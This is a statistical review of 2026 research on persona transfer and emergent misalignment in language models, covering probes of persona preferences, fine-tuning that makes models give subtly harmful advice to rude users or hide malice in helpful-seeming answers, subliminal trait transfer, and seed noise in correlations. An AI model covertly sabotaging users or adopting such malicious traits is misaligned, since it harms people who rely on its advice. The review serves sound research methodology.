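*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* investigates whether a model represents its preferences in the same way when it plays different personas. The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which task it chose from each pair. From these choices, they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model prefers. They trained a linear probe to estimate the utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task description. On tasks left out of training, the probe's estimates correlated with the utilities at 0.87.

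This first probe used the Assistant, the model's default helpful persona. The researchers then prompted Gemma to adopt six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They measured each persona's preferences separately and applied the Assistant's probe to the activations under that persona.

The probe's estimates correlated with the evil persona's preferences at 0.243, while those preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146. If the probe detected only what the Assistant likes, its correlation should also have been close to −0.146, so the two personas seem to share part of their representation of what is desirable, even though their preferences differ. The shared part that this probe detects is small, because a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance.

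The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other personas. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona's preferences, the probe did better than the correlation between the two sets of preferences. These 42 results come from seven sets of preferences in one model, so they are far from independent. The contrarian persona's probe transferred best and the slacker's worst at all five layers tested, but those layers belong to one model and processed the same tasks, so another model could give a different ranking.

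Another experiment supports a causal role for the shared representation. The researchers added the Assistant probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six prompted personas, the average probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 5% to about 95%, depending on which task received the addition.

None of this required fine-tuning, so even a repeat with new tasks and new choices would describe only one released version of Gemma.

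#### One checkpoint per character

The researchers also tested personas trained into a model's weights, using 11 LoRA checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B that another group had released, one for each character. They trained a probe on the ordinary Llama model and applied it to the 11 characters. For every character, the probe's estimates had a higher correlation with the character's preferences than ordinary Llama's preferences did. For a character trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, the correlation was 0.25 for the probe's estimates and −0.14 for ordinary Llama's preferences.

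One checkpoint per character is enough to show that the transfer is not an accident of one fine-tuning run. If each character were equally likely to score above or below the baseline, all 11 would beat it in only one experiment out of 2,048. But all 11 started from the same Llama model, so a peculiarity of that model could affect every result. The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because the researchers report its best result from five layers for each character, while the baseline involves no such choice.

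The malicious character showed the largest improvement over the baseline, but another character might come first in a second run. Determining which characters transfer best would require more checkpoints.

#### The sadist that showed no transfer

A much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, gave a different result. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,485 examples to create a sadist persona and selected one checkpoint that often chose harmful tasks and kept most of the model's general abilities. The Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe with the Assistant's at 0.05. Each probe did predict its own persona's preferences, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

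The model itself may be the reason. Qwen has more than four times as many parameters as Gemma and a different design. Changing its activations along the probe's direction also had little effect on its choices. But the researchers compared a fine-tuned sadist on Qwen with prompted personas on Gemma, so the two cases differed in both the model and the way the persona was created.

The training method is another possible explanation. The sadist was trained on a mixture of sadistic answers and bad medical and financial advice, whereas the Llama characters were trained with a different recipe. Perhaps the sadist's training created new preference representations, while the Llama characters' training reused the old ones.

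The standard for transfer also changed between the experiments. For the evil persona, the researchers compared the probe's correlation with the correlation between the two sets of preferences. For the sadist, they treated a raw correlation near zero as a failure, even though the sadist's preferences across topics were roughly the reverse of the Assistant's. If the two sets of preferences correlate at −0.4, for example, a probe correlation of −0.10 would count as transfer by the earlier standard because it is higher than −0.4.

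Finally, the result could reflect an unusual run. This seems the least likely explanation, since the seed would have to remove nearly all the transfer, but nobody has measured how much this correlation varies between runs. A useful first step would be to prompt the original Qwen to act as a sadist and apply the same probe. If the probe worked, the model would not be the problem, and it would be worth doing more fine-tuning runs to find out whether the method or the seed was.

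### From characters in stories to the assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an AI assistant picks up traits from human characters in fiction. In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some stories, the person seeking help insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers made three datasets, with 0, 100 and 2,000 of these sabotage stories, and fine-tuned the model on each with four seeds.

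Each model had 720 conversations with a polite user and 720 with a user who became rude, all about new situations such as a tripping circuit breaker. Models trained on 100 sabotage stories gave harmful advice to rude users in 16% of conversations, compared with 0.9% for models trained on none. They never gave harmful advice to polite users.

The error bars are 95% bootstrap intervals based on the four seeds, so unlike most intervals in this field, they include variation between training runs. They are probably too narrow, because a simple bootstrap on four normally distributed values gives an interval about half as wide as the standard *t* interval. That probably doesn't matter for a difference as large as 16% versus 0.9%.

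Changing the test had a bigger effect. In the main test, another language model played the user, and some of the harmful answers may have come from the assistant giving in to an unhappy user. The researchers therefore wrote fixed messages in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. Models trained on 2,000 sabotage stories still recommended the dangerous option to rude users in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario, but the rate was close to zero for models trained on 100 stories. The finding that 100 stories are enough to cause sabotage in GPT-4.1 therefore depends on the kind of conversation, which more training seeds wouldn't have revealed.

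#### Preferences that no character states

In another experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, while the narration described body language that hinted they liked or disliked the work. The researchers fine-tuned a different model, Kimi-K2.6, with four seeds per dataset, then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task.

| Model | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting media |
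|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral stories | 43% | 36% |
| Characters like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Characters dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The 50-point gap on spreadsheets is convincing with four runs on each side. The stories never mentioned logic puzzles, but stories about liking spreadsheets raised the choice of puzzles by 25 points over neutral stories. Stories about disliking spreadsheets lowered it by only 4 points, which could be variation between runs.

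#### Which characters have the most influence?

The researchers also put two kinds of character in the same dataset. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. After training on both, Kimi showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The gap was smallest between characters who gave help and characters who asked for it. Kimi showed the first group's habit in about 30% of conversations and the second group's in about 20%.

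The researchers did four runs for each pair of characters, two seeds with the habits assigned one way and two with the habits swapped, in case the bee habit is easier to learn than the crow habit. Each run trains both habits into the same model, so a run that makes the model talk more about animals in general has little effect on the difference between them. This makes four runs more informative than they would be if each run trained only one habit. The charts show every run separately.

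In one version, the characters differed only in the university named on their clothes, mugs or diplomas. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of characters from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and that of characters from other universities in 21.7%. The researchers wrote the stories with a blank for the university's name and filled it in at the end, so differences in the writing can't easily explain the gap. They trained four seeds for each assignment of habits.

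A related test shows why the model before fine-tuning is a poor control. GPT-4.1 originally picked the one of two fictional charities that focused on future generations 16% of the time. After training on stories that assigned universities to the two moral positions at random, it picked that charity 69% of the time. The figure was 72% when characters from elite universities supported the future-focused position and 45% when they opposed it. Most of the change from the original model was therefore unrelated to the universities.

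All four seeds for each dataset used the same stories. New stories generated from the same instructions might make some traits easier or harder to learn, and the error bars don't include this variation. The GPT-4.1 runs may also differ in more than the seed, because they used OpenAI's closed fine-tuning service.

### Do persona effects carry over between models?

People also use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, for example by telling a model to answer as a cautious retiree. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the effects of such prompts follow the same pattern in different models.

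Researchers asked a model to choose between answers A and B, then changed one attribute of the persona, such as its tolerance for risk. They defined the attribute's effect as the resulting change in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. They measured 57 attributes in seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it with further training.

A gain is the number by which training multiplies an effect. If risk tolerance shifts the log odds by 1.0 before training and 1.5 after it, the gain is 1.5. In OLMo-3, training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. This conflicts with the simplest theory, that training multiplies every effect by the same amount.

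Zhou and colleagues tested whether such differences are predictable by estimating separate gains from 181 questions and using them to predict answers to 45 new ones. They compared these predictions with those from a single shared gain, measuring improvement in points, each equal to 1% of the total squared size of the effects. Separate gains improved the predictions by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 points in Qwen2.5. The other five pairs showed no significant improvement after the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the gains and for testing seven pairs.

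They then used the gains from one pair of models to make predictions for another, in all 42 possible directions. With one adjustment for overall strength, these gains did worse than a single shared gain in 40 directions, and significantly worse in 29. With a second adjustment, the losses mostly disappeared, but the median improvement was only 0.03 points and no improvement was significant.

The researchers tested whether the gains failed to transfer because they had been estimated imprecisely. They injected artificial noise to see how much damage it did, and found that estimation noise explained only a small part of the gap. Similarity between gains was also a poor guide to transfer. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the old and new gains had similarity scores of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to 0.15 to 0.63 after the researchers subtracted the average gain.

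Zhou and colleagues say that the 42 transfers are not independent replications. Each pair of models appears in 12 of them, and two of the pairs share a base model. The paper's intervals come from resampling questions, so they don't show how the gains would change if a developer repeated the training.

This leaves two explanations for why the gains don't transfer: different models may respond differently to training, or each training run may produce its own pattern, even from the same base model and data. To tell these apart, researchers would have to train one base model several times and apply the gains from one copy to the others. If the gains didn't transfer there either, the problem would be variation between runs. The noise check can't distinguish the two explanations because it only addresses errors in measuring a fixed pair of models.

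### From a teacher to a student

A model trained on another model's answers can start to claim that model's identity. In an informal experiment, researchers tried to separate the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of which model's style they resemble. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 1,000 requests while imitating one another, removed any mention of the models' names, and fine-tuned three open models on the answers.

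The students' writing moved about 11 points towards the imitated model, as measured by a classifier trained to recognise the three teachers. But the rate at which they claimed to be that model rose by only 0.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 2.2. The rate at which they claimed to be the model that had produced the answers was still 17.7 points higher than for students trained on human answers.

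These averages cover 36 fine-tuning runs, mostly with one seed for each combination of student, teacher, imitated model and method of imitation. The 0.3-point figure comes from comparing each run with a reference run, in which a student was trained on the same teacher's ordinary answers. There were nine reference runs, each used in four comparisons, so an unusual one would shift all four. The reported interval and p-value are consistent with a test on about six averages, perhaps one for each pairing of teacher and imitated model, rather than 36 separate differences. Two averages for the same teacher would still share reference runs, so they wouldn't be fully independent.

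The researchers repeated one condition, Gemini imitating GPT, with two more seeds for each student. Over the three seeds, the writing moved 30.5 points towards GPT, while claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, though the interval included zero. They chose this condition because the imitation was strongest, so the repeat is good evidence that style can transfer without identity, but not good evidence of how often this happens.

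DeepSeek-V3.1 was an exception among the students. It sometimes followed the imitated model, especially when Gemini was the teacher. With one run per combination, we can't tell whether this is a property of DeepSeek or the result of picking out the largest of many comparisons.

A different researcher had already fine-tuned the same three students on ordinary answers from the same teachers. The nine results correlated at 0.83 between the two experiments, but the agreement wasn't complete. In the new experiment, training Qwen on GPT's answers reduced its claims to be GPT by 25 points.

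#### When the seed is part of the cause

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model's traits transfer to a student through unrelated data. They found that the transfer depends on both models starting from the same initial weights. The seed that produced those weights is therefore part of the cause, whereas in most experiments it is a source of noise.

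A single small training step shows why a shared start could matter. Suppose that the teacher and student both start with weights θ, and training gives the teacher a trait by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

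η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this change points in the same direction as the teacher's, multiply the two together as a dot product. The answer is η times the squared length of *J*Δ, which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait.

This argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the student's outputs then respond differently to weight changes, and the gap between the two models' outputs includes their initial differences. Imitating the teacher's numbers could then push the student in a direction unrelated to the trait. Real students also take many training steps and learn from sampled text, so the calculation explains the tendency toward transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

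Researchers usually give every run a new starting seed and average the results. But subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting seed, so if each got its own, the average would suggest that the effect doesn't happen. The experiment needs several teacher-student pairs that share a seed and several that don't.

For language models fine-tuned from a released checkpoint, that checkpoint is the shared starting point. Researchers can still vary the other sources of randomness and average over them.

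The identity experiment probably involved a different mechanism. Most of its teachers and students came from different developers. The teachers' answers were ordinary text with recognisable differences in style and content, so a student could learn something about its teacher without sharing the teacher's starting weights.

### The runs behind each result

The table lists the experiments from 2026. The unit of replication is the one that the broadest version of each claim requires.

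| Experiment | Main result | Unit of replication | Independent runs | What the error bars cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, unsafe advice and sycophancy | Rates on two topics follow a shared line | Base model | Many runs with different settings on five models; repeats with new seeds not reported | No intervals from repeated training; prediction errors for left-out models |
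| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, prompted personas | The Assistant's probe partly predicts six other personas | Base model and persona | One released model, with no fine-tuning | Tasks or responses |
| The same paper, Llama characters | The probe beats the baseline for all 11 characters | Fine-tuning run and character | One checkpoint per character; seeds not reported | Variation between runs not reported |
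| The same paper, Qwen sadist | Correlations near zero in both directions | Fine-tuning run | One selected checkpoint; seed not reported | Variation between runs not reported |
| *Story Imprinting*, sabotage by GPT-4.1 | Harmful advice after an insult | Fine-tuning run and set of stories | Four per dataset | Training seeds, but not new stories |
| *Story Imprinting*, spreadsheet preferences | Kimi adopts preferences that characters never state | Fine-tuning run and set of stories | Four per dataset | Training seeds, but not new stories |
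| *Story Imprinting*, rival characters | Kimi copies helpful characters more often | Fine-tuning run and type of character | Four per pair of characters: two seeds for each assignment of habits | Individual runs shown as points |
| *Story Imprinting*, university habits | GPT-4.1 copies characters from elite universities more often | Fine-tuning run and set of stories | Eight: four seeds for each assignment of habits | Training seeds, but not new stories |
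| Zhou and colleagues | Gains borrowed from other models add little | Training run and base model | Seven pairs of released models, with no new training | Questions |
| Informal identity experiment | Style follows the imitated model, but identity doesn't | Fine-tuning run, teacher and student | 36 imitation runs, mostly one per combination; three seeds per student in one condition | Apparently differences among averages of several combinations, not among repeats of one |

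## How does seed variation distort a correlation?

Many claims about persona transfer and emergent misalignment are correlations, such as "the more similar two personas are, the more a trait transfers between them" or "larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment." To test such a claim, researchers measure two quantities across several conditions (e.g. models, datasets or pairs of personas) and check whether they rise and fall together. They often have only one run per condition, so every data point includes a run effect.

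These run effects bias a correlation rather than averaging out over the chart. They make it look too weak if they affect the two quantities independently, and can make it look too strong if they shift both together.

### Independent noise weakens a correlation

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on each of several datasets of bad medical advice, with one run per dataset. They measure how often each fine-tuned model gives unsafe medical advice (*x*) and unsafe do-it-yourself advice (*y*) to see whether the datasets that produce more of one also produce more of the other. The true correlation is the one they would find by averaging *x* and *y* over a very large number of runs for each dataset.

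How close they get with single runs depends on each measurement's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between conditions. Say the true medical rates have a standard deviation of 8 points across datasets, and a single run adds a run effect with a standard deviation (τ) of 5 points and response noise of 1.3 points. The reliability is then 8²/(8² + 5² + 1.3²), or about 0.7. If the true do-it-yourself rates have a standard deviation of only 6.4 points, the same noise gives a reliability of about 0.6.

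Independent noise doesn't change the covariance of *x* and *y* on average, because the noise in one has nothing to do with the other. But it does increase both standard deviations. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks towards zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and Spearman's formula gives its size:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

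With a true correlation of 0.80 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the expected observed correlation is 0.80 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. The researchers would conclude that one rate accounts for about 27% of the variance in the other, when the true figure is 64%.

Averaging several runs per dataset reduces the problem. The average of *k* runs has 1/*k* of the noise variance, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula:

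reliability of the average = *k* × *R* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*)

Here *R* is the reliability of one run. Three runs per dataset raise the reliabilities to 0.88 and 0.82, and the expected correlation to about 0.68. Five runs raise the expected correlation to about 0.72. Collecting unlimited responses from a single run would raise the reliability of the medical rate only from 0.71 to 0.72.

Reliability also depends on which conditions the researchers choose. Datasets with similar effects have smaller real differences between them, but the same amount of noise. With a true standard deviation of 4 points instead of 8, the reliability of a single run drops to about 0.37. Two groups can therefore use the same procedure, find very different correlations and both be right about their own data. For the same reason, a weak correlation from single runs is poor evidence that two quantities are unrelated.

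### Shared noise can create a correlation

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in *x* and *y* are independent. In the example they probably aren't, because both rates come from the same fine-tuned model. If the model learns the training data more strongly than usual in one run, it will probably give more unsafe advice on both topics.

The covariance across the chart then has two parts:

covariance of *x* and *y* = covariance between conditions + covariance within conditions

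The part between conditions is what the researchers want to know about. The part within conditions comes from run effects that *x* and *y* share. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(*R*ₓ × *R*ᵧ) + run-level *r* × √((1 − *R*ₓ) × (1 − *R*ᵧ))

*R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the two reliabilities. The run-level *r* is the correlation between the two errors, meaning how closely a run's deviation on medical advice matches its deviation on do-it-yourself advice.

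Suppose the true correlation is zero, the run-level correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are still 0.7 and 0.6. The expected observed correlation is then 0.9 × √(0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.31. Adding datasets makes a false positive more likely. With the usual test at the 5% level, the correlation would be significant about 14% of the time with ten datasets, 39% with 30 and 89% with 100.

If the true correlation is 0.80, the two distortions happen to nearly cancel, and the expected result is 0.52 + 0.31 = 0.83. A correlation from single runs can therefore be too low, too high or about right, and you can't tell which from the chart alone.

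Measuring *x* on one run and *y* on another removes the inflation. If the seeds are independent, an unusual run then affects only one of the two quantities, and the covariance within conditions is zero on average. This requires no extra runs if researchers already have two per dataset. They can correlate *x* from the first run with *y* from the second, do the reverse, and average the two results. In the example, this would give 0.52 if the true correlation is 0.80, because attenuation remains, and zero if the true correlation is zero.

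Averaging several runs per dataset also reduces the distortion, even when both quantities come from the same runs. With no true correlation, the expected measured correlation falls from 0.31 with one run per dataset to 0.14 with three and 0.09 with five.

Separate runs can't remove every shared error. If one judge scores both topics and tends to mark blunt answers as unsafe, any dataset that teaches a blunt style will get higher rates on both topics in every run. This pattern looks exactly like a true correlation, and the researchers would need a second judge to detect the error.

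### Seeds can't make up for too few conditions

Even if researchers could remove all the noise from every point, they would still have only as many points as conditions. Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation. It transforms *r* into

*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent conditions. The researchers add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then convert both ends back into correlations.

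For a correlation of 0.72, the 95% interval is about 0.17 to 0.93 with ten conditions and 0.49 to 0.86 with 30. The formula for this interval doesn't include the number of runs. An unlimited number of runs would remove the attenuation and might raise the measured correlation to 0.80, but with ten conditions the interval would still be 0.34 to 0.95.

This creates a trade-off when the number of runs is limited. The table shows three ways to use 50 runs per quantity in the earlier example, where the true correlation is 0.80. It assumes independent errors.

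| Design | Expected correlation | 95% interval around that value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 conditions, 1 run each | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.70 |
| 25 conditions, 2 runs each | 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.82 |
| 10 conditions, 5 runs each | 0.72 | 0.17 to 0.93 |

Fifty conditions with one run each give the best chance of detecting a correlation. But the confidence interval doesn't contain the true value of 0.80, because Fisher's method gives an interval for the attenuated correlation and doesn't correct for unreliable measurements. You also can't estimate the reliability from single runs. Two runs per condition make that possible, with some loss of precision.

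### Does model size predict emergent misalignment?

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the study that fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each, reports that larger models become more misaligned after training on insecure code. The correlation between size and the average gap in alignment score is 0.67 (p = 0.012) across 13 models, the 12 open ones plus GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the researchers use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

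Fisher's method gives an interval of about 0.19 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with anything from a weak to a very strong relationship.

Differences between runs probably aren't the main problem. The between-run standard deviation is 0.53 for one gap and 0.37 for an average of two. The averages for the 13 models have a standard deviation of about 1.25, so their reliability is around 0.9. Attenuation would reduce the correlation by only about 5%, so a third seed would make little difference.

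The choice of models matters much more. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's table of results, with GPT-4o added, gives about 0.79 using the number of parameters and 0.75 using its logarithm. It isn't clear why the published figure is lower. Leaving out one model at a time, still using the number of parameters, gives correlations from 0.62 without DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.86 without its base version, so the correlation doesn't depend entirely on any one model.

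Leaving out all four models with at least 200 billion parameters has a much larger effect. The correlation among the other nine is about 0.32, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.81. The researchers say that the largest models drive the result. They cite a study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which the larger models were less misaligned, although that result wasn't significant (p = 0.07). There is no good evidence either way about the effect of size among smaller models.

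Size seems to matter at the top of the range. The four largest models have four of the five largest gaps, averaging 2.3 points compared with 0.2 for the rest. But a correlation coefficient doesn't show whether the gap grows steadily with size or jumps at around 200 billion parameters. Two of the four are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, and the data include two other pairs of a base model and its chat version. Models in a pair share their pretraining, so Fisher's interval is too narrow.

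Models from different developers also differ in more than size, and comparing models within the same family removes some of these differences. Among the Qwen models, the average gap rises from zero at 4 billion parameters to 0.3 and 0.7 for the two versions at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. The gap also grows with size among the GPT-OSS models and the Llama base models, but not among the Llama chat models. This mostly supports the researchers' conclusion, though each family has only two or three sizes.

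The researchers describe a second experiment, which used reckless medical advice, as a replication. The correlation with size was 0.90 across 12 models, with an interval of about 0.67 to 0.97. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to insecure code. But both experiments used the same open models, so the second didn't draw a new sample. If DeepSeek-V3.1 is unusually easy to misalign for a reason unrelated to its size, that would increase both correlations.

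### When two seeds count as two models

The same paper reports that models with better initial alignment tended to lose more of it during training on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002), which it sums up as "the more aligned they start, the harder they fall". It doesn't state how many data points the correlation is based on.

A correlation of −0.60 over 12 models would have a p-value of about 0.04, and the reported 0.002 requires about 24 data points. Two related results in the paper each fit about 23 points. The first is the correlation after adjusting for model size, which is still −0.60, with a p-value of 0.003. The second is a correlation of −0.15 with a p-value of 0.50, which would be 0.64 with 12 points. An appendix refers to 23 combinations of model and seed with available data, because one of the 12 models has no result for the second seed.

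The researchers therefore probably counted the two seeds of each model as independent points, although this is inferred from the published numbers and the paper doesn't state it. If they did, the p-value is another case of pseudoreplication. Both runs of a model start from the same released weights with the same initial alignment, so the second run adds no information about models with different starting points.

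The remedy is to average the runs for each model and plot one point per model. If the correlation stayed at −0.60, its interval would be about −0.87 to −0.04, compared with −0.81 to −0.25 for 23 independent points, so it would still be significant, but barely. Averaging would also reduce the noise in each point, so the correlation might become a little stronger.

A bigger problem is that the initial score seems to appear on both sides of the comparison. If the researchers calculated each model's decline as its final score minus its initial score, an error that raises the initial score lowers the calculated change by the same amount. This is the shared noise described earlier, but here it produces a negative correlation.

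The subtraction can produce a negative correlation even without measurement error. Suppose the initial and final scores have the same spread and a correlation of *c*. The correlation between the initial score and the change is then

−√((1 − *c*)/2).

If the final scores have nothing to do with the initial ones, this is −0.71. A value of −0.60 corresponds to *c* = 0.28, which would mean that models that started out better aligned still tended to end up better aligned.

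The gap between the secure and insecure copies doesn't include the initial score, so it avoids this problem. Its correlation with initial alignment is the −0.15 mentioned above, which isn't significant. The researchers suggest that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. That could be true, but using the initial score in the subtraction could produce the same pattern by itself.

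### Why 42 pairs of personas aren't 42 data points

Studies of persona transfer often compare every persona with every other one, so a few personas produce many pairs. The seven personas in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* give 42 ordered pairs, each with one correlation that measures probe transfer and another that measures how similar the two personas' preferences are. A reader could plot one correlation against the other, with one point per pair, to see whether probes transfer better between personas with similar preferences.

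These points aren't independent. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the 42 pairs have only 21 different similarity values. Each persona also appears in 12 pairs, six times as the source and six as the target, so an error in measuring the evil persona's preferences, for example, affects all 12 of its pairs.

For example, suppose each persona has a typicality score, for how typical its preferences are, and a transferability score, for how easily it transfers. Suppose also that each pair's similarity is the sum of its members' typicality scores, and its transfer is the sum of their transferability scores. The correlation across all 42 pairs then exactly equals the correlation between the two scores across the seven personas, so the pairs add no information about it.

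In this case, a correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.25 with the correct sample size of seven. Counting 42 points instead would give a p-value below 0.001. If the two scores were unrelated, a test that assumed 42 points would find a significant correlation about half the time.

Real pairs have some features of their own, so the effective number of points is probably greater than seven. But the data show strong effects of individual personas. The contrarian's probe transfers best and the slacker's worst. Unreliable probes don't explain this, because the slacker's probe predicts its own persona most accurately and the contrarian's least accurately.

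Transfer also depends on direction, which similarity can't explain. For a pair of personas, the correlations in the two directions differ by a median of 0.19, and by 0.45 for the evil persona and the mathematician.

Measurement noise could also inflate a correlation between similarity and transfer. Both numbers for a pair are correlations with the target persona's measured preferences. Noise in those preferences attenuates both correlations, so targets with noisier measurements have lower similarity and lower transfer. To avoid this, researchers could measure each persona's preferences twice and use one set to calculate similarity and the other to calculate transfer. The researchers already use separate measurements to train and test their probes, which prevents a different kind of leakage.

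The choice of personas also limits the result. The researchers selected prompted personas with varied preferences from a larger group, and the correlations between the final seven range from −0.27 to 0.51. This selection is sensible for testing whether transfer is widespread, but it leaves out very similar personas, and restricting the range of similarity usually weakens a correlation. For example, if the true correlation is 0.80 over the full range, halving the standard deviation of similarity reduces it to about 0.55.

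#### An interval over tasks

The large number of tasks can also make a correlation look more precise than it is. The Assistant's probe has a correlation of 0.243 with the evil persona's preferences over 1,000 test tasks. Fisher's method gives an interval of about 0.18 to 0.30, which is narrow because there are so many tasks.

This interval shows how much the result might vary with a different random sample of similar tasks. It doesn't include the variation from a different description of the evil persona, a different set of training tasks or another training run of Gemma, the underlying model. The variation from training tasks, at least, could be substantial. When the researchers removed one source of tasks at a time and retrained the Assistant's probe, the cosine similarity between the new and original probe directions ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, with the lowest value coming from the removal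 of Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probe's transfer may not change by the same amount as its direction.

However many tasks the researchers used, they would still have only seven personas.

#### Leaving out personas and shuffling their names

Two checks account for the dependence between pairs. One is to leave out each persona in turn, along with all 12 of its pairs. The evil persona is an obvious one to leave out first, because it is the only one whose preferences are negatively correlated with those of several others. If the relationship between similarity and transfer disappeared without it, the result would depend on that one persona.

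The other is a permutation test. Researchers shuffle the persona names in the table of similarities, moving each persona's row and column together, and recalculate the correlation with the unchanged table of transfer results. Seven names have 5,040 possible orders, so a computer can try them all. The p-value is the share of orders that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Because each shuffle keeps a persona's pairs together, the test doesn't treat them as independent.

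The test quickly becomes useless with fewer personas. Four personas have only 24 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04. The test also can't detect inflation from noise shared by both tables. Shuffling the personas breaks the link between the shared errors, so a correlation caused by those errors would look real.

Zhou and colleagues used a related test on their 57 persona attributes to check whether the pattern of gains from one pair of models (how much training strengthens or weakens each attribute's effect) helps predict results for another pair. They shuffled the attribute labels 10,000 times and compared the real pattern's predictions with those from the shuffled patterns. The real pattern did better than the shuffled average in 34 of the 42 transfers, but significantly better in only seven. They had decided in advance to call the information broadly transferable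 only if at least 22 transfers were significant.

In six of those seven transfers, using the real pattern still gave worse predictions than multiplying every attribute's effect by the same number. A permutation test can show that the labels carry some information without showing that the information is useful.

### Many settings on a few models

Large sweeps of training settings raise a similar problem. Mukherjee and colleagues found a shared line between persona rates on two topics using many settings but only five models.

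The two rates at each point come from the same fine-tuned model. That would be a problem in the earlier example, but it suits the main purpose here, which is to predict how a particular model will behave on a new topic from its behaviour on the training topic. If an unusual run raises both rates, that shared increase is part of the relationship used for prediction. It would distort a claim that some settings cause more transfer than others, because an effect of the run could look like an effect of the settings.

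Attenuation is also a minor issue, because a τ of 5 points is small compared with the very wide range of persona rates, and the reliability is therefore close to 1. But the wide range makes it easier to get a high R², so a line can fit well overall and still be off by 10 points for a particular model.

The evidence that different model families share the same line comes from only five models. Testing another hundred learning rates would show more precisely where the line lies for these five, but not whether a sixth model would fall on it. Pooling all the runs also gives Qwen2.5-14B extra weight, because the researchers varied dataset size, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay only on that model.

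If the researchers averaged each model's results into one point and found a correlation of 0.95 across the five models, Fisher's 95% confidence interval would run from 0.42 to almost 1. They also tested the fitted line by leaving out one model at a time, which gave a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe advice. That figure is a more realistic guide to how well the line would work for a new model.

The same limit applies to the finding about layers. Training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 combinations of model and topic pair. These are not 50 independent results, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, because they come from five models with ten topic pairs each. A test that counts only the direction of the effect in each model would give a p-value of 0.06 even if all five models agreed. The large reductions in unsafe advice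 among strongly affected models are better evidence than the count of 48 out of 50.

### Correcting for attenuation

Researchers who know how reliable their measurements are can reverse Spearman's formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed one by √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*). In the first example, 0.52/√0.42 recovers the true value of 0.80. This correction, called disattenuation, can produce wrong estimates for several reasons.

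Correcting a correlation for seed noise removes the expected bias, but it adds no information and magnifies the uncertainty along with the estimate. With ten conditions, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.52 is about −0.17 to 0.87. Applying the correction by dividing both ends by √0.42 gives −0.26 to 1.33, even though no correlation can be greater than 1.

The reliabilities are also uncertain, especially when they come from two or three runs per condition. If the researchers estimated both at 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 1.30.

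The correction assumes that the errors in the two quantities are independent. If both quantities are measured on the same run, the correction makes the inflation worse. In the earlier example with no true correlation, shared run effects produced a correlation of 0.31, which the correction would increase to 0.48. Researchers should therefore measure the two quantities on different runs before considering a correction.

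Finally, the reliability estimate has to include noise from training. A common way to estimate reliability is to split the test questions into two halves, calculate results for each half and correlate them. This includes variation from the questions but not from training, because both halves use the same trained model. If results vary a lot between training runs, split-half reliability will be too high and the correction too small.

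After Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average gain from each pattern, patterns from different pairs of models had a median correlation of only 0.24. They estimated split-half reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.92 for the full set of questions. Even if both patterns had the lowest of these reliabilities, correcting for this noise would raise the correlation only to 0.24/0.80, or 0.30, so the choice of questions isn't what makes the patterns look different.

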